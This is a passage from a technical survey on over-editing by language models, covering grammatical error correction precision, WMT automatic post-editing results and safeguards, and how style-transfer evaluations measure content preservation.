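Some kinds of edit are much more likely to be false than others. Labib and colleagues measured what share of each kind was missing from the reference on BEA-2019, using DeepSeek-V3 with a plain prompt and GPT-4o after fine-tuning:

| Kind of edit | DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-4o, fine-tuned |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correcting a spelling | 11% | 7% |
| Inserting an article or other determiner | 27% | 20% |
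| Inserting a preposition | 46% | 26% |
| Replacing a noun | 53% | 30% |
| Inserting an adverb | 61% | 52% |
| Inserting an adjective | 62% | 53% |
| Removing punctuation | 71% | 41% |

Misspelled words usually have one right correction, so the model and the annotator tend to agree. Nouns have many acceptable replacements, so some of the noun edits counted as false will be good ones. Inserted adjectives and adverbs are harder to justify, because leaving one out rarely makes a sentence ungrammatical. The adjective figures are probably based on only a few dozen edits, but fine-tuning reduced the rates for adjectives and adverbs less than any others in the table.

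In one of Coyne and colleagues' examples of added words, a learner wrote that driving is more convenient because you carry more in your own car "than travelling by car". GPT-4 changed the end to "than when traveling by public transportation". The learner probably meant that, but the original text mentions only cars. GPT-4 also replaced the British spelling "travelling" with the American one, which no rule of grammar requires.

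Another source sentence reads "If the film doesn't arrive on time, it immediately." In GPT-3.5's correction, the film will be "cancelled" immediately, and in GPT-4's it will be "shown". The sentence does need correcting because a verb is missing, but the context doesn't indicate which one, so it would have been safer to flag the gap than to fill it.

Models often reorder a sentence when they reword it. A learner mentioned a trip "I have recently been to and the place is Agra", and GPT-4 turned the sentence into "This reminds me of a recent trip I took to Agra". The human reference kept the learner's structure and changed only a few words. GPT-4's version keeps the meaning, but reordering can also change a claim. Long, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Intuitive Thinking*, discuss a Chinese sentence about officials who "lowered" the range of conditions that a drug may treat and banned its use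 by children. "Lowered" doesn't go with "range", and changing it to "narrowed" is enough to fix the sentence. One of their model's suggestions moved the ban to the front and added that the officials cut the range to the minimum, which isn't in the original.

Language models also make unnecessary edits to punctuation and conjunctions. When Fang and colleagues gave ChatGPT whole essays, its punctuation edits had a precision of 42%, compared with 70% for a dedicated system. For conjunctions the figures were 13% and 46%, while for spelling they were close, at 82% and 86%. *Evaluating GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on Grammatical Error Correction for Brazilian Portuguese* (2023) lists similar trivial changes, such as replacing commas with semicolons. It also counts edits that were grammatical but changed the meaning, of which GPT-3.5 made 41 and GPT-4 made 13.

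### Technical terms in Chinese theses

Overcorrection can do more harm in specialist writing, where an ordinary synonym may be the wrong word. *ScholarGEC* (Kong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied the correction of Chinese master's and doctoral theses. One example sentence describes a lake that is sensitive to climate change and produces a series of "mineral constituents" during sedimentation. Its only error is one wrong character in the phrase for "a series of".

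They asked three chatbots to correct it. All three fixed the character, but they also replaced "produces" with "forms" and altered "mineral constituents", which is a technical term in geology:

| Model | What the lake forms |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-4o mini | a series of minerals |
| Qwen 2.5 | a series of mineral combinations |
| ERNIE Bot 4.0 | a series of sediments composed of minerals |

Qwen also replaced the lake's sensitivity to climate change with "the impact of climate change", which turned a statement about the lake into one about a cause. A geologist would presumably notice these changes, but a student who trusts the chatbot's Chinese more than their own might not.

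Specialist text is a problem for correction systems generally. On thesis sentences, four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and no special training had a precision of only 19% to 26%. The best of them, a version of Qwen 2.5, had a precision of 26% on the theses, compared with 36% and 39% on two more general collections. The drop was larger for BART, an older kind of correction model, which had a precision of 10% on the theses, compared with 25% and 35% on the other collections.

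Kong and colleagues also had 20 volunteers rate corrected thesis sentences from 1 to 5. A version of Llama 3 adapted to Chinese scored 1.9 for keeping terminology consistent, but between 2.8 and 3.4 for content, completeness and language. GPT-3.5 scored 3.6 for terminology. All these models date from 2024 or earlier. Newer ones may recognize more geological terms, but they could still change them.

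### Differences between languages

Precision varies widely between languages, although much of the variation comes from the tests. Fang and colleagues used the same method in three languages and compared ChatGPT with dedicated systems built on Google's T5 models:

| Language | ChatGPT precision | Dedicated system's precision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| English (CoNLL-2014) | 50% | 72% |
| German | 60% | 75% |
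| Chinese | 29% | 42% |

ChatGPT's precision in Chinese was less than half its precision in German, but the dedicated system's precision also fell by nearly half, so the drop is not by itself evidence that ChatGPT overcorrects far more in Chinese. Relative to that system, ChatGPT did about as well in Chinese as in English. Training helps in Chinese too. Long and colleagues fine-tuned a version of Qwen3 and added a small model to choose among its suggestions. On one set of native speakers' sentences, the combination reached 66% precision, compared with 63% for a trained BART model.

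Models may overcorrect more in languages with less training data. In *Encode Errors* (2026), Qwen 2.5, prompted with a few randomly chosen examples, had a precision of 49% in English and 52% in German, but 6.5% in Estonian. Recall in Estonian was also low, at 18%, so many of the false edits were probably failed attempts to correct real errors. Judging by its name, the Estonian collection also seems to contain native speakers' writing, which would have fewer errors to correct. The paper also reports a greater tendency to overcorrect in Romanian, another language with little training data.

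*GPT-3.5 for Grammatical Error Correction* (2024) found that GPT-3.5 substantially altered sentences, including their meaning, in Czech, German, Russian, Spanish and Ukrainian, despite good precision figures for German. Scarce training data doesn't always lead to poor correction. In *Evaluation of really good grammatical error correction* (2023), Östling, Gillholm and colleagues found that GPT-3, given a few examples, far outperformed earlier Swedish systems, even though Swedish made up only 0.11% of its training data.

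### How people rate the corrections

People often like the edits that lower a model's score. Coyne and colleagues asked crowd workers to rate five versions of 200 sentences, half from BEA-2019 and half from JFLEG. Three workers scored each version from 0 to 10, and the researchers converted the scores to a scale from 0 to 1:

| Version | BEA-2019 | JFLEG |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unchanged source | 0.45 | 0.47 |
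| Dedicated system | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| Human reference | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| GPT-4 | 0.79 | 0.81 |

On the BEA-2019 sentences, GPT-4 had a lower F0.5 than the dedicated system but a much higher human rating. Some of this difference comes from errors that the human correctors missed or left alone. The GPT models and the reference were also more evenly matched than the averages suggest. Both models beat the reference by more than two points on 14 of the 100 BEA-2019 sentences, and the reference beat them by that much on 13. On JFLEG, the counts were 24 and 10.

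The workers judged only whether a correction kept the original meaning and sounded fluent and natural. Like SEEDA's judges, they didn't have to consider what the writer had asked for. They gave the "public transportation" sentence 9 out of 10, while the reference, which kept the learner's odd comparison with cars, got 4. Their agreement was modest, with a kappa of 0.32 on BEA-2019 and 0.41 on JFLEG.

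Annotators who are asked to look for overcorrection often find it. Fang and colleagues had three postgraduate students assess how ChatGPT, GECToR, a T5 system and the commercial checker Grammarly corrected 150 sentences. ChatGPT's corrections were the most fluent and left the fewest errors, but they overcorrected the most. In *ChatGPT or Grammarly?* (2023), annotators found that ChatGPT overcorrected 30 times, missed three errors and made three wrong corrections. Both studies defined overcorrection by comparison with reference corrections, so some of these edits may be reasonable alternatives. *Does Correction Remain A Problem For Large Language Models?* (2023) likewise found that GPT-3.5 reworded sentences but usually kept them grammatical and close to the original meaning.

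### How much of the measured overcorrection is real

Fang and colleagues rescored the CoNLL-2014 corrections against more references, using ten human corrections of each sentence. ChatGPT's best F0.5 rose from 0.53 to 0.72, almost equal to the average human corrector's 0.73, but the T5 system's score also rose, from 0.67 to 0.81. The gap between the two systems shrank by only about 30%, so a shortage of references explains only part of ChatGPT's disadvantage.

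Another way is to judge each edit that the reference lacks. Li, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Roles of Large Language Models in Chinese Grammatical Error Correction*, had GPT-4-Turbo sort a model's edits into three groups. Correct edits fix an error, wrong edits fail to, and reasonable edits are absent from the reference but keep the meaning and add no errors. Their version of precision leaves the reasonable edits out altogether:

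precision = correct edits / (correct edits + wrong edits)

This formula raised GPT-3.5's precision on Chinese learners' sentences from 24% to 54% and Qwen-72B's from 27% to 67%. Recall rose by only about one percentage point for each. If many of the false edits had been alternative fixes for real errors, recall should have risen more, so the gain in precision must come mostly from leaving out harmless but unnecessary edits.

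Based on these figures, roughly 25 of every 100 edits by GPT-3.5 were correct, 21 were wrong and 54 were reasonable. For Qwen-72B, the split was about 28, 14 and 58. These estimates are approximate because the two scoring methods may divide edits differently, and they depend on GPT-4-Turbo's judgement. That judgement may be lenient, since one version that Li and colleagues themselves present as correct changes a soldier's promise to fight into a promise to fight "to the end".

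Labib and colleagues ran a similar comparison for English with the fine-tuned GPT-4o. They asked two other language models to compare 1,730 of GPT-4o's corrections with the differing reference corrections and say which was better, or whether both were equally valid. Two people decided the cases where the models disagreed. GPT-4o's version won 36% of the time, the reference won 26%, and 38% were ties, so about 74% of the corrections were judged at least as good as the reference.

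The human decisions were less favourable to GPT-4o than the overall total. Judging by the published percentages, people decided about 36% of the cases and called more than two-thirds of those a tie. When they chose a side, they preferred the reference somewhat more often than GPT-4o's version. People decided only the disputed cases, which aren't representative, but most of GPT-4o's outright wins came from the judgments of other language models. Fine-tuning had also removed many unnecessary edits, so the result is weak evidence of how a chatbot with an ordinary prompt would perform.

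The two studies nevertheless give similar estimates of actual damage. In the Chinese study, about 20% to 30% of the edits that neither matched the reference nor otherwise fixed an error were wrong. In the English study, the reference was better in 26% of the disputed corrections. Most measured overcorrection therefore does no obvious harm, but it is still unrequested, and in the Chinese study these harmless edits made up more than half of the total. Neither study covers the models of 2026. Those models may make fewer wrong edits, but their low precision with plain prompts suggests that they still make many unnecessary ones.

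## Automatic post-editing of translations and the risk of making them worse

An automatic post-editor takes a sentence and its machine translation and returns a corrected translation. The machine translation is often good already, so a post-editor can correct many errors and still make translations worse overall. The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) held its first post-editing competition in 2015. Entrants can't see inside the system that made the translations. They train their post-editors on sentences with their machine translations and a professional translator's corrections.

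### Translation edit rate and the do-nothing baseline

Translation edit rate (TER) is the edit distance between a translation and a reference translation, divided by the length of the reference. Unlike ordinary edit distance, it counts moving a group of neighbouring words as one edit. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "Non parliamo italiano", which a system translated as "I don't speak Spanish!" The correct translation, "We don't speak Italian.", has five tokens, counting the full stop. Three of them differ from the system's output, so the system's translation has a TER of 60%.

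A TER score depends heavily on the reference. If another translator had written the reference as "None of us speaks Italian.", even the correct version above would have a TER of 67%. Human-targeted TER avoids this problem by using a human correction of the translation being tested as the reference. For one set of translations, *Findings of the WMT 2018 Shared Task on Automatic Post-Editing* (Chatterjee, Negri and colleagues, 2018) reports a TER of 16.8 against human corrections and 42.2 against independent translations of the same sentences. The TER scores below are human-targeted unless stated otherwise.

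The TER of WMT's do-nothing baseline measures how much work the raw translations leave for a human corrector, so a post-editor with a higher TER has added to that work. The human correctors also started from the machine translation and had no reason to replace acceptable phrases, so a post-editor that swaps one good phrase for another raises TER. That is appropriate if the aim is minimal editing, but an excellent new translation can score worse than doing nothing.

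### The competitions from 2015 to 2020

The early competitions used phrase-based translation systems, which assemble a sentence from short translated phrases. From 2018 they also used neural systems, in which a neural network generates the whole sentence, usually more fluently. Chatterjee, Freitag and colleagues (2020), in *Findings of the WMT 2020 Shared Task on Automatic Post-Editing*, compare the do-nothing baseline with the best entry in each competition:

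| Year | Languages and subject | Translation system | TER, do nothing | TER, best entry | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2015 | English–Spanish, news | Phrase-based | 23.84 | 24.15 | +0.31 |
| 2016 | English–German, IT | Phrase-based | 24.76 | 21.52 | −3.24 |
| 2017 | English–German, IT | Phrase-based | 24.48 | 19.60 | −4.88 |
| 2017 | German–English, medical | Phrase-based | 15.55 | 15.29 | −0.26 |
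| 2018 | English–German, IT | Phrase-based | 24.24 | 18.00 | −6.24 |
| 2018 | English–German, IT | Neural | 16.84 | 16.46 | −0.38 |
| 2019 | English–German, IT | Neural | 16.84 | 16.06 | −0.78 |
| 2019 | English–Russian, IT | Neural | 16.16 | 16.59 | +0.43 |
| 2020 | English–German, Wikipedia | Neural | 31.56 | 20.21 | −11.35 |
| 2020 | English–Chinese, Wikipedia | Neural | 59.49 | 47.36 | −12.13 |

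In the 2018 shared task, the largest improvement was 6.24 points on phrase-based translations but only 0.38 on neural ones. A team from Microsoft and the University of Edinburgh won on the phrase-based translations and came a close second on the neural ones. *MS-UEdin Submission to the WMT2018 APE Shared Task* (2018) suggested that these results might mark the end of neural post-editing for strong neural systems specialised in one subject. It added that no entry, including the team's own, would have beaten leaving the translations unchanged if the organizers had put as much effort into the translation system as the teams did into their post-editors.

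Post-editors also had less than half as much human-corrected training data for the neural translations. But the quality of the translations seems to matter more than the type of system that produced them. In 2017, the best entry improved the German–English medical translations by only 0.26 points; these were phrase-based but already good. The Wikipedia translations of 2020 were neural, but they were poor because they came from general-purpose systems not adapted to the subject, and post-editors improved them greatly.

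Huawei won both contests in 2020. Human raters gave its main English–German entry 82.2 out of 100, compared with 71.5 for the unedited translations and 83.5 for the human corrections. The difference between Huawei's entry and the human corrections was not statistically significant. However, Huawei's post-editor received a second translation of each sentence from Google Translate, so some of the improvement may have come from a better translator.

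The organizers also counted how many translations each entry changed, and whether the changes brought them closer to the human correction. The figures for 2019 come from Chatterjee, Federmann and colleagues (2019), in *Findings of the WMT 2019 Shared Task on Automatic Post-Editing*. All figures except those in the "already perfect" column are averages over the entries:

| Translations | Already perfect | Changed | Share of changed ones that improved | Share of changed ones that worsened |
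| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2018, phrase-based | 15% | 75% | 55% | 28% |
| 2018, neural | 25% | 33% | 34% | 48% |
| 2019, English–German | 25% | 24% | 46% | 35% |
| 2019, English–Russian | 61% | 12% | 24% | 55% |
| 2020, English–German | about 7% | 69% | 58% | 24% |
| 2020, English–Chinese | under 1% | 98% | 63% | 25% |

A translation counts as perfect if the human corrector left it alone. Changed translations that were neither improved nor worsened stayed equally close to the human correction. Automatic post-editors changed fewer translations when the translations were good, but their changes were also more likely to make a translation worse. For English–Russian, the average entry changed only one translation in eight and still worsened more than twice as many as it improved.

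"Worsened" means only that the text moved away from one person's correction. To see whether the extra changes were acceptable alternatives, the organizers scored some entries against both the correction and an independent translation. If a post-editor mostly replaces good wording with other good wording, adding the second reference should lower its TER more than that of the unchanged text. That happened with the phrase-based translations of 2018, where TER fell by 0.97 points for the best entry and 0.48 for the unchanged text, but not with the neural translations of 2019, where it fell by 0.46 points for the average entry and 0.57 for the unchanged text. One additional reference covers few of the possible alternatives, so this is weak evidence, but it gives no sign that most of the extra changes in 2019 were harmless.

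### Why better translations are easier to damage

The effect of translation quality follows from simple arithmetic. As an illustration, suppose a post-editor repairs half of the bad translations it receives and damages a tenth of the good ones. These are the results for 100 translations:

| | 30 bad, 70 good | 5 bad, 95 good |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bad translations repaired | 15 | 2.5 |
| Good translations damaged | 7 | 9.5 |
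| Net change | +8 | −7 |

The post-editor behaves the same way in both cases, but in the second there is little to repair and much to damage. If it repairs a share r of the bad translations and damages a share d of the good ones, it breaks even when the share of bad translations is

b = d / (r + d)

If a post-editor repairs half of the bad translations (r = 0.5) and damages a tenth of the good ones (d = 0.1), it breaks even when one translation in six is bad. If only five in 100 are bad, a post-editor with the same repair rate must damage fewer than about 2.6% of the good ones to be worth using. Precision in grammar correction also falls on cleaner texts, because they contain fewer errors to fix and more correct text to change by mistake.

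The example gives a repair and a damaged translation equal weight, and assumes that the two rates stay constant as quality rises, though in practice the repair rate tends to fall. About 395 of the 1,023 English–Russian translations in 2019 needed correction, well above one in six, but the main entry from Dublin City University and its partners improved only 57 translations and worsened 130.

One reason is that the errors in good translations are harder to correct. Neural translations have fewer problems with word order, so a larger share of their errors concern word choice. In 2018, replacements made up 54% of the post-editors' edits to neural translations, compared with 40% for phrase-based ones.

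Good translations also provide fewer corrections to learn from. *UdS Submission for the WMT 19 Automatic Post-Editing Task* (2019) notes that only a small part of the real training data contained actual corrections. To make up for this, teams added artificial examples, about 19 million for the English–German neural translations, compared with 13,442 real ones. *Giving the Old a Fresh Spin* (2025) attributes overcorrection mainly to this imbalance, because the artificial corrections change more than necessary. These post-editors overcorrected without any preference training, which is relevant to the dispute over what causes over-editing.

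### Deciding whether to edit

One safeguard is a quality estimator, a program that predicts how good a translation is without seeing a reference translation. The post-editor then works only on translations the estimator flags as bad. In the example with five bad translations, suppose the estimator flags four of them and a tenth of the 95 good ones. The post-editor repairs two and damages about one, so the net loss of seven becomes a net gain of about one. For a net gain, the estimator must flag bad translations at more than 3.8 times the rate at which it flags good ones. If it flags both at the same rate, it can reduce the loss but can't turn it into a gain.

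Fondazione Bruno Kessler, an Italian research institute, used a softer version in 2019. Its system predicted whether each translation needed no, light or heavy editing, and gave the post-editor that prediction as a label. For English–German, the main entry improved 115 translations, worsened 50 and lowered TER by 0.47 points. For English–Russian, it improved 49, worsened 67 and raised TER by 3.18 points. An alternative entry changed only 26 of the Russian translations, but made 18 of them worse.

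*Quality-Aware Self-Correcting Speech Translation on an Edge Device* (2026) describes a system that uses a quality estimator to decide when to correct a translation. In one setting it changed 580 of 1,012 sentences. The paper divides each sentence's change in COMET by the amount of editing, measured as the TER between the old and new versions. COMET is a quality score from a neural network trained on human ratings. The median ratio was slightly positive (+0.0048), but the mean was slightly negative (−0.0019). The typical correction therefore helped a little, while a minority of large rewrites brought little benefit or did harm.

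A quality estimator can also act after editing, by choosing between the edited and unedited versions. Bering Lab, a South Korean company, did this in 2020 by predicting the TER of each version and keeping the one with the lowest prediction. It submitted two entries for English–German:

| Entry | Translations changed | Share of changed ones that improved | TER |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| More cautious | 42% | 66% | 27.96 |
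| Less cautious | 71% | 54% | 27.61 |

Both entries beat the score of 31.56 for leaving the translations unchanged. The more cautious entry made a higher share of helpful changes but finished slightly behind the other, because about 93% of the translations needed some correction. Huawei's winning system had no safeguard against overcorrection. A gate that suits good translations can block too many needed corrections when most of the text is faulty.

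### Limiting what the post-editor can change

A quality estimator can mark individual words as well as whole sentences, which shows the post-editor where to make changes. *Giving the Old a Fresh Spin* describes a method that uses these word-level marks to constrain the post-editor while it generates text. The method improved the TER of existing post-editors by 0.65 points for English–German, 1.86 for English–Hindi and 1.44 for English–Marathi. These gains are relative to other post-editors, so they don't by themselves show that editing was better than leaving the translations unchanged.

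The method depends on the accuracy of the marks, which is still low. Lavie and colleagues report that the best entry in WMT's 2025 contest for systems that mark translation errors matched human annotators' marks with an average F1 of only 13%, while a second human annotator reached 47%. *In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026) found that xCOMET, a widely used estimator, marked 6.77 errors per paragraph, while human annotators marked 0.72. A post-editor that acted on all those marks would try to correct a lot of text that was already correct.

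Other systems are designed to favour copying the existing translation. Unbabel, a Portuguese translation company, won the English–German contest in 2019 with a system that penalises output that strays from the source sentence and its existing translation. It lowered TER by 0.78 points, improving 187 translations and worsening 110. A joint entry from Sheffield and Imperial College London used a copying mechanism and changed only 72 of the 1,023 translations, of which 29 improved and 35 got worse. Its TER was 16.84, the same as for the unedited translations.

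The effect of these safeguards is hard to judge because the competition results don't include the same systems without them. Pohang University of Science and Technology came second in 2019 with a post-editor for which the organizers describe no special safeguard. It improved 127 translations and worsened 41, a better ratio than Unbabel's.

Copying the existing text more often may limit the damage a post-editor does, but it doesn't help it find the right correction. *Confident but Wrong* (2026) compares two models on English–Sinhala translations. Google's Gemma copied the existing text in 71.5% of the cases examined and corrected it successfully in 4.0%. The translation model NLLB copied the text in 48.0% of cases and corrected it successfully in 2.5%, and its edits worsened TER by 5.8 points. The paper concludes that NLLB's over-editing was too severe to fix with restrictions during generation.

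### Language models as post-editors

Language models still don't reliably improve strong translations compared with leaving them unchanged. Researchers tried GPT-4 as a post-editor soon after its release in 2023, and Lavie and colleagues report that in 2024 language models could improve neural translations even for underrepresented languages. But in 2025, most of the translations in the competition also came from language models, and post-editors again struggled to improve them, as they had when neural translation replaced phrase-based translation.

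WMT (2025) asked entrants to correct translations "with as few changes as possible". It gave them optional estimates of each translation's quality and of where its errors were. The test covered 6,000 translations from English into six languages. The main measure was the change in score on a version of COMET that needs no reference translation and runs from 0 to 1, so leaving a translation unchanged scores exactly zero.

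| Entry | Method | Average change | Languages improved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SurreyPAI 1 | Translate again, with a model chosen using the quality score | +0.020 | 6 of 6 |
| Phrase 1 | Improve fluency, reasoning through the corrections | +0.003 | 2 of 6 |
| Phrase 3 | Correct errors only | −0.006 | 1 of 6 |
| Pacifico | Explain the errors, then correct them | −0.006 | 1 of 6 |
| Phrase 2 | Improve fluency | −0.010 | 1 of 6 |
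| SurreyPAI 2 | Blank out the marked errors and fill the gaps | −0.011 | 0 of 6 |

Only one entry improved the translations in all six languages, and it retranslated the sentences rather than making minimal edits. Its output moved only slightly closer to human translations on one reference-based measure (a gain of 0.010) and slightly further from them on another. Phrase, a translation software company, used OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini models. Its entry that corrected only errors did a little better than the one that improved fluency, but both did worse than leaving the translations unchanged.

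Icelandic was the exception, as five of the six entries improved its translations, probably because more of these were poor to begin with. The entry that corrected only errors raised scores for Icelandic by an average of 0.027 but lowered them for every other language. For Icelandic, it also gained more than twice as much per unit of editing as the entry that retranslated.

Results can be better on specialist texts, where a general translator may choose the wrong terms. In *Diagnose, Then Repair* (2026), unedited English–German translations scored 86.4 on COMET, which compares a translation with a reference. Post-editing raised the score to 89.4 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and to 89.6 with the larger of two Gemma 3 models. But the result can depend on the metric. For English–Chinese, post-editing with the smaller Gemma model raised the COMET score by 3.3 points but lowered the score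 on CometKiwi, which doesn't use a reference, by 1.8 points.

The same paper shows that language models can differ widely in how often they judge that a translation needs editing. After Claude Sonnet 4.5 corrected 4,031 German translations, several models checked whether any still contained errors. Sonnet 4.5 flagged 32% of its own corrected translations, while the older Claude 3.5 Haiku flagged 5%. If Sonnet 4.5 also decided when to stop editing, nearly a third of the translations would go through another round.

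### How often language models alter good translations

Kanojia and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 changed almost every translated document they gave it to post-edit. They needed reference translations for WMT's 2026 competition, so they generated up to 26 machine translations of each of 3,277 documents, used quality estimators to pick the best, and had GPT-5.5 post-edit those. It changed 99.5% of the documents with one prompt and 99.9% with another that also included xCOMET's error marks. With a third prompt, in which they asked for minimal edits and warned that the quality scores were unreliable, it still changed over 98%.

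These figures count a document as changed even if only one word was altered. With the first two prompts, however, the edited text's median similarity to the original was only 0.59 and 0.56, which suggests extensive rewriting. Those two prompts also caused GPT-5.5 to lose some content it should have kept, while its edits with the minimal-edit prompt preserved such content better than the unedited translations had.

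No one counted how many of the documents were already correct, but xCOMET, which usually marks too many errors, found none in 14% of the chosen translations. Some of those may have been fluent text in the wrong language, a problem that affected up to 154 documents and that xCOMET often misses. GPT-5.5 left under 2% of all documents unchanged, so even if all 154 were among that 14%, it must have altered more than three-quarters of the rest of that group.

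Editing every document with the minimal-edit prompt cut the number flagged as being in the wrong language from 154 to 19, and 18 of those 19 were false alarms. But fewer than 5% of the documents had this problem, and the average score on MetricX, which estimates translation errors on a scale from 0 to 25, worsened from 4.07 to 4.52. Kanojia and colleagues caution that both averages are within the range of good human-rated translations, and that MetricX had wrongly given better scores to some of the wrong-language text.

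Their final system therefore chose translations in the right language from the start. It used GPT-5.5's version only to repair translations that were in the wrong language or had one of the worst 5% of MetricX scores for their language pair. For the low-scoring translations, the edited version also had to score at least as well as the original. The system replaced only 29 of the 3,277 documents. About 160 fall into the worst 5%, so the edited version passed the test less than a fifth of the time. The comparison favoured the unedited text, because the system had already used MetricX to choose the best available translation.

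Developers are also training translation models to post-edit. Cohere's *North Small Translate* (2026) is trained to repair drafts whether or not the errors are marked. Its training examples come from a stronger language model that post-edited another system's translations. It may have learned to make unnecessary changes too, unless the developers filtered them out of the examples.

WMT (2026) has replaced the correction contest with one in which systems must decide whether a translation is free of errors. The organizers want to identify translations that people can publish or use without further human work. A post-editor could use the same decision to determine when to leave the text alone.

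## Keeping content fixed while changing style

Changing "She goes to school every day because she likes it" to "She attends school daily, as she finds it enjoyable" is over-editing if the user asked for a grammar fix, but it may be just what the user wants if they asked for a more formal version. Researchers call the second task style transfer, which means changing one quality of a text, such as its formality, toxicity or difficulty, while keeping what it says. In style transfer, as in paraphrasing, most of the wording can change, but the content must stay the same, which here means who goes to school, how often and why. A translation post-editor can avoid over-editing by leaving a text alone, but a system asked for a new style fails if it returns the source unchanged.

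### Three measures that conflict

Most evaluations score style accuracy, content preservation and fluency separately. Style accuracy is the share of outputs that a classifier, trained on texts labelled by style, assigns to the requested style. Content preservation is how much of the source's meaning the output keeps. Researchers usually estimate it from the words the two texts share, using BLEU, or from the similarity of their embeddings (vectors that represent their content). Fluency is how natural and grammatical the output is, which another classifier can score.

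A system can do well on some of these measures by ignoring the others. Krishna, Wieting and Iyyer (2020), in *Reformulating Unsupervised Style Transfer as Paraphrase Generation*, point out that a system could answer every request for Shakespearean English with "Wherefore art thou Romeo?" and score well on style and fluency. In their test of transfer between Shakespeare and tweets, copying the source scored 100 out of 100 for content but 0.1 for style.

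*Evaluating Style Transfer for Text* (Mir, Felbo and colleagues, 2019) tested three systems, at various settings, that rewrote negative restaurant and business reviews as positive and vice versa. In all three, stronger changes of style tended to go with worse content preservation and less natural text.

### Combining the scores sentence by sentence

Averaging each measure over a whole test set can hide this conflict. Suppose two systems have to make two messages more formal, "gonna be late, sorry" and "u coming or not?":

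| System | Output | Style | Content | Fluency | Product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | gonna be late, sorry | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A | The report is attached. | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B | I apologise, but I will be late. | 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 |
| B | I'm starving! | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

System A averages 0.5 for style, 0.5 for content and 1 for fluency. System B averages 0.5, 0.45 and 1. The geometric mean of these averages is 0.63 for A and 0.61 for B, so A looks slightly better, although neither of its outputs is usable because each scores 0 for either style or content. If we multiply the three scores for each sentence first and then average the products, A gets 0 and B gets 0.45.

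Krishna and colleagues proposed this second method as a joint score:

J = (1/N) × Σ style(x) × content(x) × fluency(x)

Here N is the number of sentences, and style and fluency are each 0 or 1. An output in the wrong style therefore scores zero, however faithful it is.

They showed that the problem affects published results. Their deliberately useless system copied the source 40% of the time and otherwise returned a random sentence in the target style. On a formality benchmark, the geometric mean of its averages was 58.9, compared with 58.7 and 58.5 for two neural systems from 2019 and 2020. Its joint score was much lower than theirs, at 7.3 compared with 20.0 and 18.6. Of the 23 earlier papers they surveyed, only three had combined the measures sentence by sentence and given each system an absolute score.

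The joint score still doesn't measure over-editing directly. If a user wants one rude word removed and the system rewords the whole message politely, J can be high as long as the new wording scores well on the similarity measure.

### Why word overlap penalizes requested changes

Word overlap has a worse problem in that it counts the requested changes as lost content. The formal sentence about school shares four of its nine words with the source and no pairs of neighbouring words. "She goes to school every day because she hates it" shares nine of its ten words and seven of its nine pairs, so it scores far higher even though it reverses the girl's attitude.

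Mir and colleagues tried to fix this by masking style words. They trained a simple classifier to tell positive reviews from negative ones, then took the words that influenced it most and replaced them with a placeholder in both the source and the output. "What a nice café" and "What an awful café" then become almost identical, while "This is an awful café" still scores lower because of its needless rewording. Masking also helped human raters, who no longer had to decide which words to ignore. Their agreement on content preservation rose from a kappa of 0.17 to 0.30, which is still low.

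The method relies on a list of style words, but a word's role can depend on its context. Mir and colleagues give the example of "dog" in "That is a man with a dog" and "That man is a dog". They kept their list short to avoid masking content, so some style words are left unmasked and still count as differences.

Many words carry both style and content. If an evaluation masks a list of style words that includes "may" and "will", it treats "The drug may help" and "The drug will help" as identical and misses the change of claim. Changing politeness can also change content, as when "Could you possibly send it by Friday?" becomes "Send it by Friday" and no longer leaves room to refuse. The survey *From Theories on Styles to their Transfer in Text* (2021) calls it debatable whether a system can change the emotion of a text at all without distorting its content.

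Researchers kept using similarity scores partly because they seemed to match human ratings. In *A Meta-Evaluation of Style and Attribute Transfer Metrics*, Pauli, Augenstein and Assent (2025) suspected that the test data made the scores look more reliable than they were. They built a set of 500 rewrites in which each source had two versions. One changed the style a lot but kept the content, and the other stayed close to the source's wording but contained a planted error. For the headline "President of China lunches with Brazilian President", the faithful positive version has the two presidents "strengthen important ties over lunch". The other has the Chinese president enjoying lunches with "the Brazilian first lady".

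This table shows how strongly each measure correlated with human ratings of content preservation, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none:

| Measure | Outputs of earlier systems (five datasets) | Planted errors and large style changes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BLEU against the source | 0.57 | −0.17 |
| Embedding similarity | 0.62 | 0.01 |
| BLEURT, a trained similarity score | 0.68 | 0.29 |
| Token probabilities from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
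| Llama 3 (70B), asked for a rating | 0.64 | 0.82 |

The unfaithful rewrites in the new set were deliberately made to look like the source, so the right-hand column is a stress test and doesn't show how the measures perform on ordinary outputs. The results still support the conclusion of Pauli and colleagues that a content measure has to account for which change the user requested.

Both Llama measures use that information. The smaller model estimates how probable each output token is under three instructions: rewrite the source in the requested style, paraphrase it, or repeat it. The measure takes the highest of the three probabilities for each token, then averages the logarithms of these highest values across all tokens. "Enjoys" is plausible in a more positive headline, but "first lady" is improbable under all three instructions and lowers the score.

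The usual joint score for detoxification, which means removing insults and abuse from a message while keeping its point, includes a "fluency" measure that is actually the overlap in letter sequences between the output and a human reference. *Evaluating Text Style Transfer* (Protasov, Babakov and colleagues, 2025) found that this measure had a near-zero correlation with human ratings of fluency in five of nine languages, including English. The paper suggests replacing it with translation metrics such as COMET. It also proposes giving full marks for style once an output is as neutral as the human reference, which removes the reward for toning it down further.

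*RT-SFT* (2026), which tests a new transfer method on formality, detoxification and two other tasks, still relies mainly on older measures, namely a style classifier and BLEU.

### Deleting style words or paraphrasing the whole sentence

Systems differ in how much of the source they try to keep. Li, Jia and colleagues (2018), in *Delete, Retrieve, Generate*, assumed that a few phrases carry the style and that the rest can stay. Their method has three steps:

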